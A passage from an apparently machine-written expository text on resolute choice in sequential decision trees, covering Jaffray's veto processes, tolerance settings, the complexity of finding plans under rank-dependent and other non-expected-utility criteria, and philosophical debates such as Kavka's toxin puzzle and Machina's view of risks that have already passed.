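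Each subagent still scores continuations by what can happen from its own decision point onward. The rest of the tree affects its behaviour only through the list of plans, so the planner can work backwards even though the subagents' choices are no longer separable.

A single veto removes a plan, so its survival depends on the least tolerant subagent it might reach. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) reports a similar result in a model of international bodies that decide by consensus. The most demanding proposal that can pass is the most demanding one that the least willing member will allow, regardless of how many other members are opposed.

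### Whether the root should accept

When the later subagent's tolerance is below 2, the root gets Enter-Gamble, which scores 20, although staying out would have scored 23. The process picks the best plan left without giving the root a chance to object. Yet by Jaffray's own definition of tolerance, a root with the same tolerance should refuse Enter-Gamble, because it scores 3 less than staying out, which the root could have done without anyone's help.

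The case against staying out is also weaker by then. Enter-Settle dominates staying out, but the later subagent has just ruled out Enter-Settle. Compared with Enter-Gamble, staying out yields 4 more in E1, 8 less in E2 and 1 less if E doesn't happen. Neither of these two plans dominates the other, so the root has no reason to ignore its own criterion.

Removing Stay out at the beginning also strengthens the later subagent's position, because its veto of Enter-Settle then leads to Gamble. If the root could still stay out, the same veto would leave the later subagent with a score of only 8 after E, so it would do better to accept Settle.

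Members in van Elteren and Kleshnina's model compare a proposal with the outcome if the group fails to agree, while Jaffray's subagents compare a plan with the best continuation on the list. If failing to agree meant staying out, and the later subagent compared plans with staying out, it could accept Enter-Settle with no tolerance, though it would still be tempted to gamble once the root had entered.

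A planner could keep the sophisticated plan as a fallback and let the root veto any plan that scores too far below it. In the Enter tree, the root would then stay out whenever its own tolerance was below 3 and the later subagent's was below 2. The agents would sometimes carry out a dominated plan, but only when the better plan was unavailable.

### The strong veto process

Jaffray's other version needs less calculation because it discards more plans at each stage. For each move at a decision point, the subagent keeps only the best listed continuation that begins with that move, and only if it is within the subagent's tolerance. At a last decision, each move has just one continuation, so the two versions can differ only at earlier decisions.

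Suppose an executive launches a venture that may succeed immediately and pay 40. If it doesn't, a manager chooses between building a plant and selling the venture for shares. If the manager builds and E happens, a third subagent chooses between gambling and settling, with the same payoffs as in the Enter tree. The table gives the payoffs when there is no immediate success, along with the MAX+MIN scores.

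| Plan | E1 | E2 | not-E | Manager's score | Executive's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build-Gamble | 0 | 12 | 6 | 12 | 40 |
| Build-Settle | 5 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 45 |
| Sell | 3 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 43 |

Suppose everyone has a tolerance of 3. In the simple process, nobody vetoes anything, and the executive chooses Build-Settle. In the strong process, the manager keeps only one way of building, Build-Gamble. The executive then has to choose between Build-Gamble and Sell, and it chooses Sell. The manager has discarded Build-Settle and kept Sell, even though it scores the two equally.

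The strong process can also fail where the simple one succeeds. Two subagents may each tolerate every plan on the list, but the strong process rejects all the plans if none contains a continuation that both subagents keep.

### When no plan survives

Suppose a chance event leads to one of two decisions, A or B, and at each the subagent can either settle for 5 or take a gamble that yields 0 or 12. Both subagents have a tolerance of 1. The list contains two plans: one is to gamble at A and settle at B, and the other is the reverse. Each subagent vetoes the plan that would make it settle, so no plan is left.

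Jaffray suggested that a longer list might produce an agreement. Here it does, because both subagents accept a plan to gamble at both decisions. The planner can find that plan by combining weights. For the states that lead to A, it can use the weights from the calculation that chose gambling at A, and it can do the same for B. This works because the weighted total is a sum over these two groups of states.

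Combining acceptable halves works only if no other plan dominates the combination. In the extended Enter tree, both subagents who decide after staying out want to hold, but the plan that lets them both hold can't go on the list because Enter-Settle dominates it.

The definition of dominance can also determine whether agreement is possible. So far, one plan has dominated another only if it did at least as well in every state. Jaffray also allowed a definition for sets of probability distributions, under which one plan dominates another if every distribution in the set gives the first plan at least as good a chance as the second of reaching any given payoff, and a better chance in some case.

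The difference matters in a tree from *Resolute Choice in Sequential Decision Problems with Multiple Priors*, by Fargier, Jeantet and Spanjaard. As in Jaffray's tree with the coin and the 90-ball urn, a subagent can bet on red or black after heads, and on red or yellow after tails. A correct bet on black or yellow pays 100, and a correct bet on red pays slightly less, say 97. By the worst-case rule, each later subagent scores red at 32.3 and the other colour at 0. The root also scores betting on red after either result at 32.3, but it scores black after heads and yellow after tails at 33.3, because the coin gives that plan a 1/3 chance of winning however many of the 60 non-red balls are black.

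If dominance is judged state by state, no plan dominates betting on red both times, so that plan can go on the list, and both later subagents accept it. Under the definition for sets of probabilities, the black-and-yellow plan dominates it because it has the same chance of winning and a larger prize. Each of the three remaining plans includes a bet on black or yellow, and one of the later subagents scores that bet at 0. If the tolerance is below 32.3, no plan survives, and the planner has no others to add.

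Fargier and colleagues study agents who commit themselves to the root's best plan. The simple process selects the same plan when tolerance is unlimited and the plan is on the list. In their tree, this commitment would gain the root 1 point, but whichever subagent had to bet would give up its entire guaranteed score, so it seems reasonable for that subagent to refuse.

Jaffray did not say what should happen after a failure. The planner could ask for more tolerance, return to the sophisticated plan, or use a compromise based on regret, as in Jeantet, Perny and Spanjaard's *Sequential Decision Making with Rank Dependent Utility*.

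### Setting the tolerance

There is good reason to expect some tolerance even among self-interested agents. Ghosh and Halpern (2017) point out in *Games With Tolerant Players* that stated payoffs may not capture everything people care about. Someone may be indifferent to a small difference in payoff, or may find switching from a recommended strategy a nuisance.

Small tolerances can also represent errors in the payoffs. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2003) proves that, when players do not randomise and each player's strategy comes within a small tolerance of the best achievable payoff at every decision point, the strategies form an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium of some game with nearly the same payoffs. A similar argument supports a tolerance of 2 in the Enter tree. Lowering both of Gamble's payoffs by half a point and raising both of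 Settle's by the same amount would give each option a score of 11, making the later subagent indifferent.

The planner has to decide when to measure the loss. Jaffray measures it at the decision point where the subagent makes the concession. Another approach discounts the loss back to the start. Mailath and colleagues trace this approach to the economist Roy Radner and illustrate the difference with a two-player prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times. In each round, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1.

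Suppose each player cooperates until someone defects, and each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. A player gains by defecting only in the last round, where it brings 1 extra point. With 51 rounds, that point is worth about 0.005 at the start, so if players measure the loss from cooperating at the start, a tolerance of 0.01 allows cooperation throughout. If they measure the loss when they decide, any tolerance below 1 leads to defection in every round, because each player defects in the last round, therefore also in the one before it, and so on.

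Discounting the loss can make a harmful plan look acceptable. In another example from Mailath and colleagues, a single agent chooses in each period whether to continue and lose nothing or stop and lose 1. If the agent plans to stop in period 44, the loss discounted to the start at the same rate is less than 0.01, so the agent would tolerate the plan even though stopping never helps. Measuring the loss at the decision point avoids this problem, and that is also where a later subagent would object.

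Comparing tolerances between subagents is harder. Jaffray thought willingness to cooperate has an operational meaning when the subagents use the same criterion on the same scale. A single subagent's scores can change scale without changing any choice. If the later subagent in the Enter tree used the midpoint of the best and worst payoffs instead of their sum, Gamble would beat Settle by only 1, and a tolerance of 1 would express the same willingness to cooperate.

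The process never compares one subagent's score with another's, so an executive and a manager who value outcomes differently could each have a tolerance in their own units. But the planner could not claim that equal numbers meant equal sacrifices. If the subagents could hide their intentions, they might also misreport their tolerances.

A fixed tolerance also doesn't depend on how much a concession helps anyone else. In the Enter tree, settling lowers the later subagent's score by 2 and raises the root's by 5, but the later subagent's decision would be the same if the root gained 500. Ghosh and Halpern find a similar threshold in a prisoner's dilemma where a player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player a larger benefit. Cooperation is acceptable to a player whose tolerance is at least c, whatever the size of the benefit. In experiments they cite, players cooperated more when the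 mutual benefit of cooperating was larger, so a realistic tolerance may have to grow with what others gain.

More tolerance doesn't always help the root. Ghosh and Halpern prove that greater tolerance never removes an equilibrium in their games, but it can remove a plan in the simple veto process. In a version of the venture where building pays 20 if E doesn't happen and selling always pays 10, the manager scores Build-Gamble and Sell at 20 and Build-Settle at 25. The executive scores Build-Gamble at 40, Sell at 50 and Build-Settle at 45.

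If everyone has a tolerance of 1, the last subagent vetoes Build-Settle, the manager accepts the other two plans, and the executive gets Sell. If everyone has a tolerance of 2, the last subagent accepts Build-Settle. The manager now has a plan worth 25, so it vetoes Sell. The last subagent's higher tolerance therefore lowers the executive's score from 50 to 45.

### How the list affects the result

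Each subagent judges a plan against the best continuation on the list, so whoever writes the list can influence the result. If the list contained only Enter-Settle, the planner would cut Gamble, and the later subagent would accept Settle even with a tolerance of zero. But Gamble would remain in the real tree, and the later subagent could still choose it.

Adding plans can also leave no plan that every subagent accepts. In the example with decisions A and B, suppose the list contains only the plan to gamble at A and settle at B. Both subagents accept it because neither has a better continuation available. Adding the reverse plan gives the subagent at B a reason to veto the original, and the subagent at A vetoes the addition.

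A list based on weighted totals can leave out useful compromises. Suppose the later subagent in the Enter tree can also hedge, for 3.5 in E1 and 7 in E2. No other plan dominates entering and hedging, but no weights give that plan the highest total. Hedging beats gambling only if E1 has more than about 1.43 times the weight of E2, and it beats settling only if E1 has less than about 1.33 times the weight. The later subagent scores hedging at 10.5, so with a tolerance between 1.5 and 2 it would accept the hedge and veto settling. The root would score Enter-Hedge at 23.5, above both Enter-Gamble and Stay out. Jaffray noted that methods from multicriteria decision making, which deals with conflicting objectives, can find undominated plans that weighted totals miss.

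van Elteren and Kleshnina describe a similar compromise between separate agents, where a proposer asks for less to avoid a veto. They also found that the freedom to do so can reduce what others will tolerate. In their model, two members take turns proposing how much the other should give up, and a veto costs the responder 0.5. Considering only the current round, the responder will give up at most 0.5. If a veto would end all substantive cooperation and the next round counts for 0.8 as much as this one, it will give up as much as 0.9.

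That threat works only if the proposer would carry it out by making empty proposals from then on. A proposer who can demand any amount would rather make a modest demand that the responder would accept. The threat stays credible if the proposer can choose only between the original demand and the empty proposal. Without that restriction, the members can still agree in every round, but on demands of 0.5.

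## Finding an acceptable plan in a large tree

The veto processes start from a list of undominated plans, and the trees so far have had only a handful of these. Suppose a tree has ten stages, and at each stage a subagent picks one of two moves and then a chance event has one of two outcomes. A plan has to cover 1 decision point at the first stage, 2 at the second, 4 at the third and so on up to 512 at the tenth, or 1,023 in all. There are therefore 2¹⁰²³ plans, a number with 308 digits, while the tree has only 349,525 decision points.

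Under expected utility, the planner doesn't need the list, because working backwards visits each node once. *Efficient Tree Generation for Globally Optimal Decisions under Probabilistic Outcomes* (Öztürk, Punla-Green and Servi, 2025) uses working backwards in a method that maximises expected reward when earlier outcomes restrict later actions. But working backwards works only if the best continuation at a decision point stays the best whatever the rest of the tree contains.

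### Rank-dependent utility

Much of the work on large trees concerns rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982. List the possible payoffs from worst to best as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. The score starts with the utility of the worst payoff and adds each step up, multiplied by a function φ of the chance of getting at least that far:

score = u(x₁) + φ(chance of x₂ or better) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + φ(chance of x₃ or better) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

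The function φ goes from 0 for an impossible event to 1 for a certain one. If φ(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility.

Take φ(p) = p² and the Enter tree, with a probability of 0.6 for not-E and 0.2 each for E1 and E2. Treating payoffs as utilities, the root's scores are:

- Enter-Gamble: 0 + 0.8² × 12 + 0.6² × 8 = 10.56
- Enter-Settle: 5 + 0.6² × 15 = 10.4
- Stay out: 4 + 0.6² × 15 = 9.4

After E, Gamble scores 0.5² × 12 = 3 and Settle scores 5, so the later subagent prefers to settle, while the root prefers to gamble. This is the reverse of their conflict under MAX+MIN.

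Decision weights help to explain the change. *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility* (2001) starts from a general model in which a lottery's score is a weighted average of utilities, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. In Enter-Gamble, the payoffs of 0 and 12 are equally likely. Their weights are 0.36 and 0.28 at the root, but 0.75 and 0.25 after E. The 12 is a middling payoff at the root but the best one left after E, so this φ gives it less weight relative to the 0 than it had at the root.

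The root's preference also depends on the payoff if E does not occur. If that payoff were 0 instead of 20, the root would prefer settling, by 0.8 to 0.48. A planner who has looked only at the second decision therefore can't tell which continuation to keep for the root. Working backwards still finds the sophisticated plan, here Enter-Settle, but it can delete the plan the root most prefers.

### Searching for the root's favourite

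The root's favourite plan is the one a fully resolute agent would carry out, and comparing a compromise with it shows how much the root gives up. Jeantet (2008), in *Décision séquentielle dans l'incertain*, reports that finding this plan under rank-dependent utility is NP-hard. This means the problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a general polynomial-time method, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of nodes.

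An NP-hard problem may still be manageable in practice. Jeantet describes a search that divides the plans into groups and calculates an upper bound on the scores in each group. If a group's bound is below the score of a plan already found, the planner discards the whole group.

The bound comes from an imaginary lottery that stochastically dominates every plan in the group, meaning it is at least as likely as any of them to reach any given payoff. For the two ways of entering, the best available chances are 1 for getting at least 5, 0.8 for at least 12 and 0.6 for 20. No single plan offers all three, but a lottery that did would score 5 + 0.8² × 7 + 0.6² × 8 = 12.36, so neither way of entering can score more. The planner can find each of these chances by working backwards, because each is an expected payoff with 1 for reaching the target and 0 for missing it.

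Suppose the planner has already scored Enter-Gamble at 10.56. Staying out cannot score more than 9.4, so the planner can ignore everything that follows it. In this tree that spares the planner from evaluating one plan, but in a large tree a single comparison may eliminate most of the plans.

Jeantet tested the search on the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, where a contestant decides at each question whether to answer, use a lifeline or leave with the money. The search took less than a second on a simple model with 14,400 decision points. On a more detailed model with 75 million decision points, in which the contestant may or may not know each answer, it took about 50 minutes with a convex φ, such as p², and about 67 minutes with a concave one.

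For agents whose φ makes them risk-seeking, *Computing rank dependent utility in graphical models for sequential decision problems* offers another method, which expresses the search as a mixed integer program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers). Good general-purpose software exists for such problems, but solving them can still take very long.

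### Why weighted expected utility is easier

Weighted expected utility also violates independence, but Gilbert and Spanjaard found a polynomial-time method for it. Each outcome has two values, u and w, and a plan's score is its average u divided by its average w. They guess a score λ, give each outcome the value u − λw, and work backwards through the tree, as under expected utility, to find the plan with the highest average value. If that average is positive, the plan's score is above λ and becomes the next guess. They stop when the score no longer rises.

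The Allais tree takes two rounds. The planner starts with the plan to take the sure 3,000 dollars, which gives a λ of 0.152. At the later decision, the sure money is worth 0.5625 − 0.152 × 0.6965 = 0.457, and the gamble is worth 0.8 − 0.152 = 0.648. The planner switches to the gamble, which raises λ to 0.2. The gamble is still worth more at that λ, so taking it is the best plan at the root.

Working backwards is valid here because a single number, λ, summarizes everything about the rest of the tree that matters to the later decision. The two subagents disagree because they use different values of λ. If λ were 0.808, the later subagent's own best score, the sure money would be the better choice. The method applies the root's λ to the later decision, so the plan it finds isn't necessarily one that the later subagent will accept.

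Gilbert and Spanjaard tried this method on trees with 349,525 decision points, where it needed fewer than four rounds on average and took less than a second. They have no polynomial guarantee for the number of rounds; a related method does, but it took nearly four seconds. On the detailed quiz-show model, the two methods took 73 and 104 seconds, much less than Jeantet's search for rank-dependent utility, although the computers were nine years apart.

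### Plans that include a random choice

Weighted expected utility is a special case of skew-symmetric bilinear utility, which compares lotteries in pairs instead of giving each one a score. It assigns each pair of outcomes a number for how strongly the agent prefers one to the other, then averages that number over independent draws from the two lotteries. The agent can then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so every plan may lose to some other plan. Gilbert and Spanjaard choose the plan that loses by the least in its worst pairwise comparison.

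In their example with three dice, a die's margin over another is its chance of winning minus its chance of losing. A beats B by 14/36, B beats C by 6/36, and C beats A by 6/36. The worst defeat is 6/36 for A and C and 14/36 for B. But an agent that picks A with probability 3/13, B with 3/13 and C with 7/13 breaks even on average against every die.

Finding the best plan under this criterion is NP-hard if the plan must specify a single move at every decision point. It takes polynomial time if subagents may randomise, because the planner can then treat the probability of reaching each node as a continuous variable and solve a linear program. This is still slower than the method for weighted expected utility: in Gilbert and Spanjaard's tests, the linear program took 74 seconds on trees of depth 12, while the other method solved trees of depth 20 in under a second.

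Randomising also simplifies the risk-seeking case of rank-dependent utility, where the mixed integer program becomes a linear one. It can raise the score too. In an example from Jeantet, φ is 0.45 for probabilities above 0 and up to 0.7, and 1 for higher probabilities. An even chance of 10 or 1 scores 1 + 0.45 × 9 = 5.05, and a sure 5 scores 5. If the agent takes the gamble with probability 0.4 and the sure 5 otherwise, it gets at least 5 with probability 0.8. Since φ(0.8) = 1, the mixture scores 1 + 4 + 0.45 × 5 = 7.25.

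A randomised plan like this is hard for a subagent to keep to. Once the random draw has selected the sure 5, the subagent again scores the gamble slightly higher, and scores a new draw higher still. A planner who uses randomised plans to save computing time may therefore give subagents new reasons to deviate.

### When the probabilities are unknown

Even scoring a single plan can be difficult with a set of probability distributions. Fargier and colleagues prove that finding a plan's worst-case expected utility is NP-hard, even if each unknown probability can be anything from 0 to 1. They start from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true-or-false variables meets every condition in a list. Each condition requires at least one of three variables to have a specified value. They turn each variable into an uncertain event that appears in several branches of a tree, and set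 the utilities so that a branch has utility 1 only if its condition fails. The worst-case expected utility is then zero exactly when some assignment meets every condition.

The problem is hard because the same event affects many branches and must have the same probability in all of them. A separable tree has no such links between branches, as with rectangular sets, so the planner can work backwards, solving a small linear program at each chance node. This procedure solved separable trees of nearly 3 million nodes in about 66 seconds on average.

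For other trees, they work backwards with sets of plans, dropping a plan only if another has at least as high an expected utility under every distribution. The number of plans left depends heavily on how imprecise the probabilities are. In trees with 2,047 nodes, an average of 3 plans remained at the root when each probability could vary by 0.01, but more than 300 remained when it could vary by 0.5. With the wider intervals, some runs at every setting exceeded the limit of 1,000 seconds.

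The table lists the results for the root's best plan. The Hurwicz criterion here is a fixed-weight average of a plan's best and worst expected utilities over the set. Gilbert and Spanjaard cite the result for this criterion.

| Criterion | Difficulty of finding the root's best plan |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | Proportional to the size of the tree |
| Weighted expected utility | Polynomial, and randomising brings no gain |
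| Skew-symmetric bilinear utility, definite moves | NP-hard |
| Skew-symmetric bilinear utility, randomised moves | Polynomial |
| Rank-dependent utility, definite moves | NP-hard |
| Rank-dependent utility, randomised moves, risk-seeking agent | A linear program |
| Worst-case expected utility, separable tree | A small linear program at each chance node |
| Worst-case expected utility, linked probabilities | NP-hard even to score one plan |
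| Hurwicz criterion over a set of distributions | NP-hard |

Without probabilities, the two threshold rules of Fargier and Guillaume can be applied in polynomial time because they satisfy weak monotonicity. In all these results, difficulty is relative to the size of the tree, which grows exponentially with the number of stages. With two moves and two chance outcomes at each stage, every extra stage multiplies the number of decision points by about four.

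### Keeping several plans at each decision

A planner can find a compromise by working backwards and keeping several continuations at each decision point. Gilbert and Spanjaard describe a procedure of this kind, published by Thomas Nielsen and Jaffray in 2006, for rank-dependent utility. It eliminates any plan that is much worse than the best one at some decision point. Among the remaining plans that no other plan stochastically dominates, it selects the one rated highest at the root.

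That condition is stricter than comparing plans state by state. If E1 and E2 are equally likely, winning 12 in E1 stochastically dominates winning 11 in E2, although it pays less when E2 happens. In the Enter tree, MAX+MIN gives the same outcome as the simple veto process, because Enter-Settle still dominates Stay out after the planner has eliminated Enter-Settle.

Jeantet and Spanjaard, in *Une approche de choix résolu à la Jaffray*, adapted Jaffray's approach to imprecise probabilities. Each subagent receives the continuations that all later subagents find acceptable and adds its own possible moves in front of them. It then applies two filters:

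- **E-admissibility.** It rejects any continuation that isn't best under some distribution in the set.
- **Tolerance.** It scores the rest by the Hurwicz criterion and vetoes any outside its tolerance.

At the end, the algorithm picks the highest-scoring plan that reaches the root. The filters matter because the sets of plans grow quickly. If 10 continuations remain at each of two later decisions, a move that may lead to either has 100 combinations, and a move one stage earlier may have 10,000. Jeantet and Spanjaard report handling complete binary trees of more than 65,000 nodes.

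The argument for the E-admissibility filter is that a subagent is unlikely to carry out a continuation that isn't optimal under any distribution. But some good compromises aren't optimal under any distribution, including hedging after entering in the Enter tree. A planner who needs agreement may do better to drop the filter and accept larger sets.

### Minimising the largest regret

Jeantet and colleagues replace the fixed tolerance with a measure of regret. In their method for rank-dependent utility, a subagent's regret is the amount its score falls short of the best it could have had from its decision point. The planner multiplies each regret by a weight for that subagent and looks for the plan whose largest weighted regret is smallest:

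largest regret of a plan = the maximum, over the decision points it may reach, of weight × (best score there − score of the plan's continuation)

MAX+MIN is twice the rank-dependent score when φ is ½ for every probability strictly between 0 and 1, so the Enter tree can illustrate the method. With equal weights, the regrets are:

| Plan | Root | Later subagent | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter-Gamble | 5 | 0 | 5 |
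| Enter-Settle | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay out | 2 | not reached | 2 |

Stay out ties for best, although Enter-Settle dominates it. If the root stays out, the later subagent's decision never arises, so the plan avoids that subagent's regret. Breaking the tie in favour of Enter-Settle would solve the problem only when the weights are equal. If the later subagent has 1.5 times the root's weight, Enter-Settle has a largest regret of 3 and Stay out alone ranks best.

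Jeantet and colleagues set two objectives for a plan: a high score from the start and little incentive to deviate later. Neither objective excludes dominated plans, and Gilbert and Spanjaard mention an undominated result only for Nielsen and Jaffray's procedure. It is therefore safer to remove dominated plans before comparing regrets. In the Enter tree, only the two ways of entering then remain, and Enter-Settle is chosen unless the later subagent has more than 2.5 times the root's weight.

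Jeantet and colleagues provide a search procedure, and their tests cover both objectives and computing effort. Scoring a plan by its largest regret makes searching easier, because adding earlier moves to a continuation can never reduce that regret. Suppose the later subagent has three times the root's weight. Settling then already has a regret of 6, so a planner who has found Enter-Gamble, with a largest regret of 5, can discard every plan that includes settling. But calculating a regret requires the best score at that decision point, and finding that score under rank-dependent utility is the same NP-hard problem as before, on a smaller tree.

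Unlike a veto process, this method always returns a plan, and it takes account of how much a concession helps others. In the Enter tree, the later subagent gives up 2 because the root would otherwise lose 5. But the method doesn't limit the size of the concession. If every payoff were ten times as large, it would still select Enter-Settle once the dominated plan was removed, and the later subagent would give up 20. The planner would still need to know whether that subagent would tolerate the loss.

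## Whether a later subagent will keep to a plan it dislikes

Compromise plans such as Enter-Settle depend on a later subagent making a move that it would not choose if it started afresh. A subagent that has declared enough tolerance still has to make that move when the time comes. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent would make it.

### The case for resolute choice

McClennen, who introduced resolute choice, defended it mainly by pointing out what sophisticated choosers lose. In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), he describes an entrepreneur who offers a sophisticated agent his services for a modest fee. As with the contract in the Allais tree, the agent accepts, although it would do better without him whatever happened. A resolute agent can keep to its plan without his services, so it doesn't pay the fee.

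In *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Lotito works through one of McClennen's examples. At the root, the agent can take a prospect that pays 2,401 dollars with probability 0.34 and 1 dollar otherwise. If it declines, it gets nothing with probability 0.66, and with probability 0.34 it chooses between 2,400 dollars for sure and a 33/34 chance of 2,500 dollars. The agent has preferences like those in the Allais tree. At the root, it most prefers the plan to decline the prospect and then gamble on the 2,500 dollars, but if it reached the later choice, it would take the sure 2,400.

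A naive agent declines the first prospect, reaches the choice and takes the $2,400, so it has given up a prospect that paid a dollar more with the same probabilities. A sophisticated agent takes the $2,401 prospect. A resolute agent declines it and later gambles, and so gets the prospect it ranked highest.

McClennen expected agents to be resolute only in trees where both the earlier and the later self do better under the plan than they would if they failed to be resolute. Enter-Settle meets this condition when the alternative is to stay out, because each subagent then scores 2 points more.

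The 2,500-dollar plan may not meet the condition. Suppose the same random draw decides both of the root's options. If the 0.34 event happens, a sophisticated root would have left its later self with 2,401 dollars for sure. That self prefers even 2,400 dollars to the gamble, so only the earlier self gains from resolve. The condition is easier to meet when the alternative is to buy commitment. Under the contract in the Allais tree, for example, the later self has to gamble anyway and wins 100 dollars less.

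McClennen's argument also assumes that a procedure is rational if it brings better results. Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, follows David Velleman in disputing this. Success is a sensible test for an action or a plan, but choosing a standard of rational choice by its success already relies on a standard of rational choice, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. Verbeek concludes that naive, sophisticated and resolute planning can each be rational in the right circumstances. McClennen may still have shown that being resolute would be good, but that leaves open whether a later subagent can be resolute.

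### The toxin puzzle

Critics who accept separability reply that agents can make resolutions but cannot carry them out. If so, an agent who tries to be resolute will end up choosing naively, which in the Enter tree leads to Enter-Gamble, the plan the root subagent likes least. Lotito reports that Karni and Safra thought it unreasonable to suppose that an agent aware of its later preferences would embark on such a plan.

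The best-known illustration of the difficulty is Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire shows someone a vial of toxin that causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. He will pay the person a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. Once paid, they can keep the money without drinking it. Kavka rules out external incentives and tricks such as hiring a hypnotist.

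Most people would gladly drink the toxin for a million dollars. But by the afternoon, drinking it would only make them ill. A person who foresees this expects not to drink, and it is hard to intend something while expecting not to do it. According to *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely, though not universally, agree that an ordinary rational agent could not form the intention just by making a decision.

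The toxin plan satisfies McClennen's condition, since the midnight self and the afternoon self both prefer a million dollars and a day's illness to neither. McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier hold that a rational agent follows the way of deliberating that serves it best overall, even when this requires a particular action that doesn't. An agent that always chose the best action at the time would never get the million, so in their view someone who did well to adopt the plan ought to drink the toxin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that many people find this conclusion completely counterintuitive and count it against the theory.

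The later subagent in the Enter tree is in a similar position, because the root has already entered and gambling can't undo that. But settling is easier to defend than drinking the toxin. Settling guarantees 5 when gambling may yield 0, whereas drinking the toxin brings no benefit once the money has arrived. Someone could refuse the toxin and still settle without being inconsistent.

### Precedents and plans

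Some replies offer a reason to comply that still holds at the time of the later decision. The psychologist George Ainslie argued that repetition can provide one, because people who expect to face the same temptation again may treat today's choice as a precedent, a sign of what they will do next time.

Suppose someone gives the current period a weight of 1 and every later period a weight of one half, and can have 6 now or 10 next period. If the choice comes up only once, they take the 6, because the 10 is worth only 5 to them now. But suppose the same choice will come up again next period, and they expect to repeat whatever they do today. Waiting both times is worth 5 + 5 = 10, and taking the 6 both times is worth 6 + 3 = 9, so they wait.

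This works only if today's choice affects the next one, or the person believes it does. A known last occasion is also a problem, because that choice sets no precedent. The person will give in then, and knowing this removes the reason to resist on the occasion before. The Enter tree contains only one such decision, so Ainslie's reply doesn't apply unless the subagents expect to face similar trees later.

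The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that an action can also acquire value from what it symbolises. For someone who fears putting on weight, one extra helping can stand for overeating in general, even if it makes almost no difference to their weight. The person then prefers to refuse the helping when it is offered, so they no longer have to act against their preference.

Michael Bratman, another philosopher, started from the idea that intentions are useful because people organise their lives around plans. He argued that a rational planner is under some pressure to stick to a plan unless there is a problem with it. He also thought the planner should consider how they will see things when the plan is over, and generally avoid changes they will regret.

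Bratman applied this to Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can receive $10,000 for moving up one setting, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers one more step, although the highest settings are excruciating. Bratman's planner decides in advance where to stop, and keeps to the decision because abandoning it every week would end in regret.

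Regret is a weaker reason to keep to other plans. Someone who takes the million and doesn't drink the toxin will have no reason to regret it the next day. A later subagent that gambles in the Enter tree will regret it in E1, where it gets nothing, but not in E2, where it gets 12. Bratman later moved away from the idea that rational agents sometimes act against their current preferences. He suggested instead that they may be under rational pressure to change those preferences.

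The philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman question whether the self-torturer needs a plan. He has to stop early enough, but it doesn't matter exactly when. The Enter tree has no such leeway, since a single move decides whether the plan succeeds.

### Risks that have already passed

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, denied that the later subagent must dislike the plan. In his example, a mother has one indivisible gift and would be equally happy for her daughter Abigail or her son Benjamin to have it. She thinks a coin toss is fairest. Abigail wins, and Benjamin argues that his mother should toss again because she prefers a coin toss to simply giving Abigail the gift. She refuses because Benjamin has already had his chance.

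Machina claims that a risk someone has lived through is "gone in the sense of having been consumed". It still affects the person's preferences, just as an earlier meal affects what they want for supper. He therefore expected the later subagent in the Allais tree to gamble willingly.

Lotito treats Machina's model as substantially the same as McClennen's, since both agents make the same moves and both violate separability. But their motives differ. McClennen's agent carries out a move it would reject if it started afresh, while Machina offers a reason why an agent shouldn't see the decision as a fresh start.

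The coin toss is persuasive partly because it is about fairness. Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, points out that equity and the children's expectations commit the mother to the result, whatever her attitude to risk. Someone who has survived a 0.75 chance of winning nothing has no such obligation to others to gamble. The example therefore shows that past risks can matter, but it gives less support to the claim that they should matter when only money is at stake.

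### Choices that nobody will make

Wakker also showed that resolute choice is more demanding than most authors had assumed. In his example, a coin toss leads to one of two decisions. After heads, the agent can take an even chance of 112 dollars or nothing, an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, or 40 dollars for sure. After tails, it can take only the 100-dollar gamble or the sure 40. These are the root's scores under rank-dependent utility, with functions estimated from experiments:

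| Choice after heads | If it would gamble after tails | If it would take 40 after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble for 112 | 26.0 | 25.6 |
| Gamble for 100 | 24.2 | 23.9 |
| Sure 40 | 23.9 | 25.7 |

The best plan is to gamble for $112 after heads and for $100 after tails. Suppose the coin lands heads and we want to know how a resolute subagent ranks its other two options, the $100 gamble and the sure $40. The usual method keeps the planned choice after tails fixed, so the $100 gamble ranks higher, by 24.2 to 23.9. Wakker argues that the choice after tails should vary too, because without the $112 gamble the best plan would have been to take $40 either way. On this view, the sure $40 should rank higher, by 25.7 to 24.2.

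A planner looking for a compromise needs this ranking of second-best options. To work out the ranking, a resolute subagent must consider what would have happened at a decision it will never reach. If someone else would have made that decision, the subagent needs to know what that person would have chosen.

Wakker anticipated that some readers would dismiss such considerations as "vacuous promises". An agent that likes to choose between two equally good options by flipping a coin can take one and say that it would have taken the other if the coin had landed differently. Nobody will ever test that claim. Wakker replied that anyone who accepts resolute choice must accept such claims too, and that readers who find this absurd may have found a reason to reject resolute choice. He also counted intractability as a drawback of resolute choice, because the current decision depends on everything that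 could have happened but didn't. Machina answered that people can ignore long-past events whose effects have faded.

### Acting against a preference without being irrational

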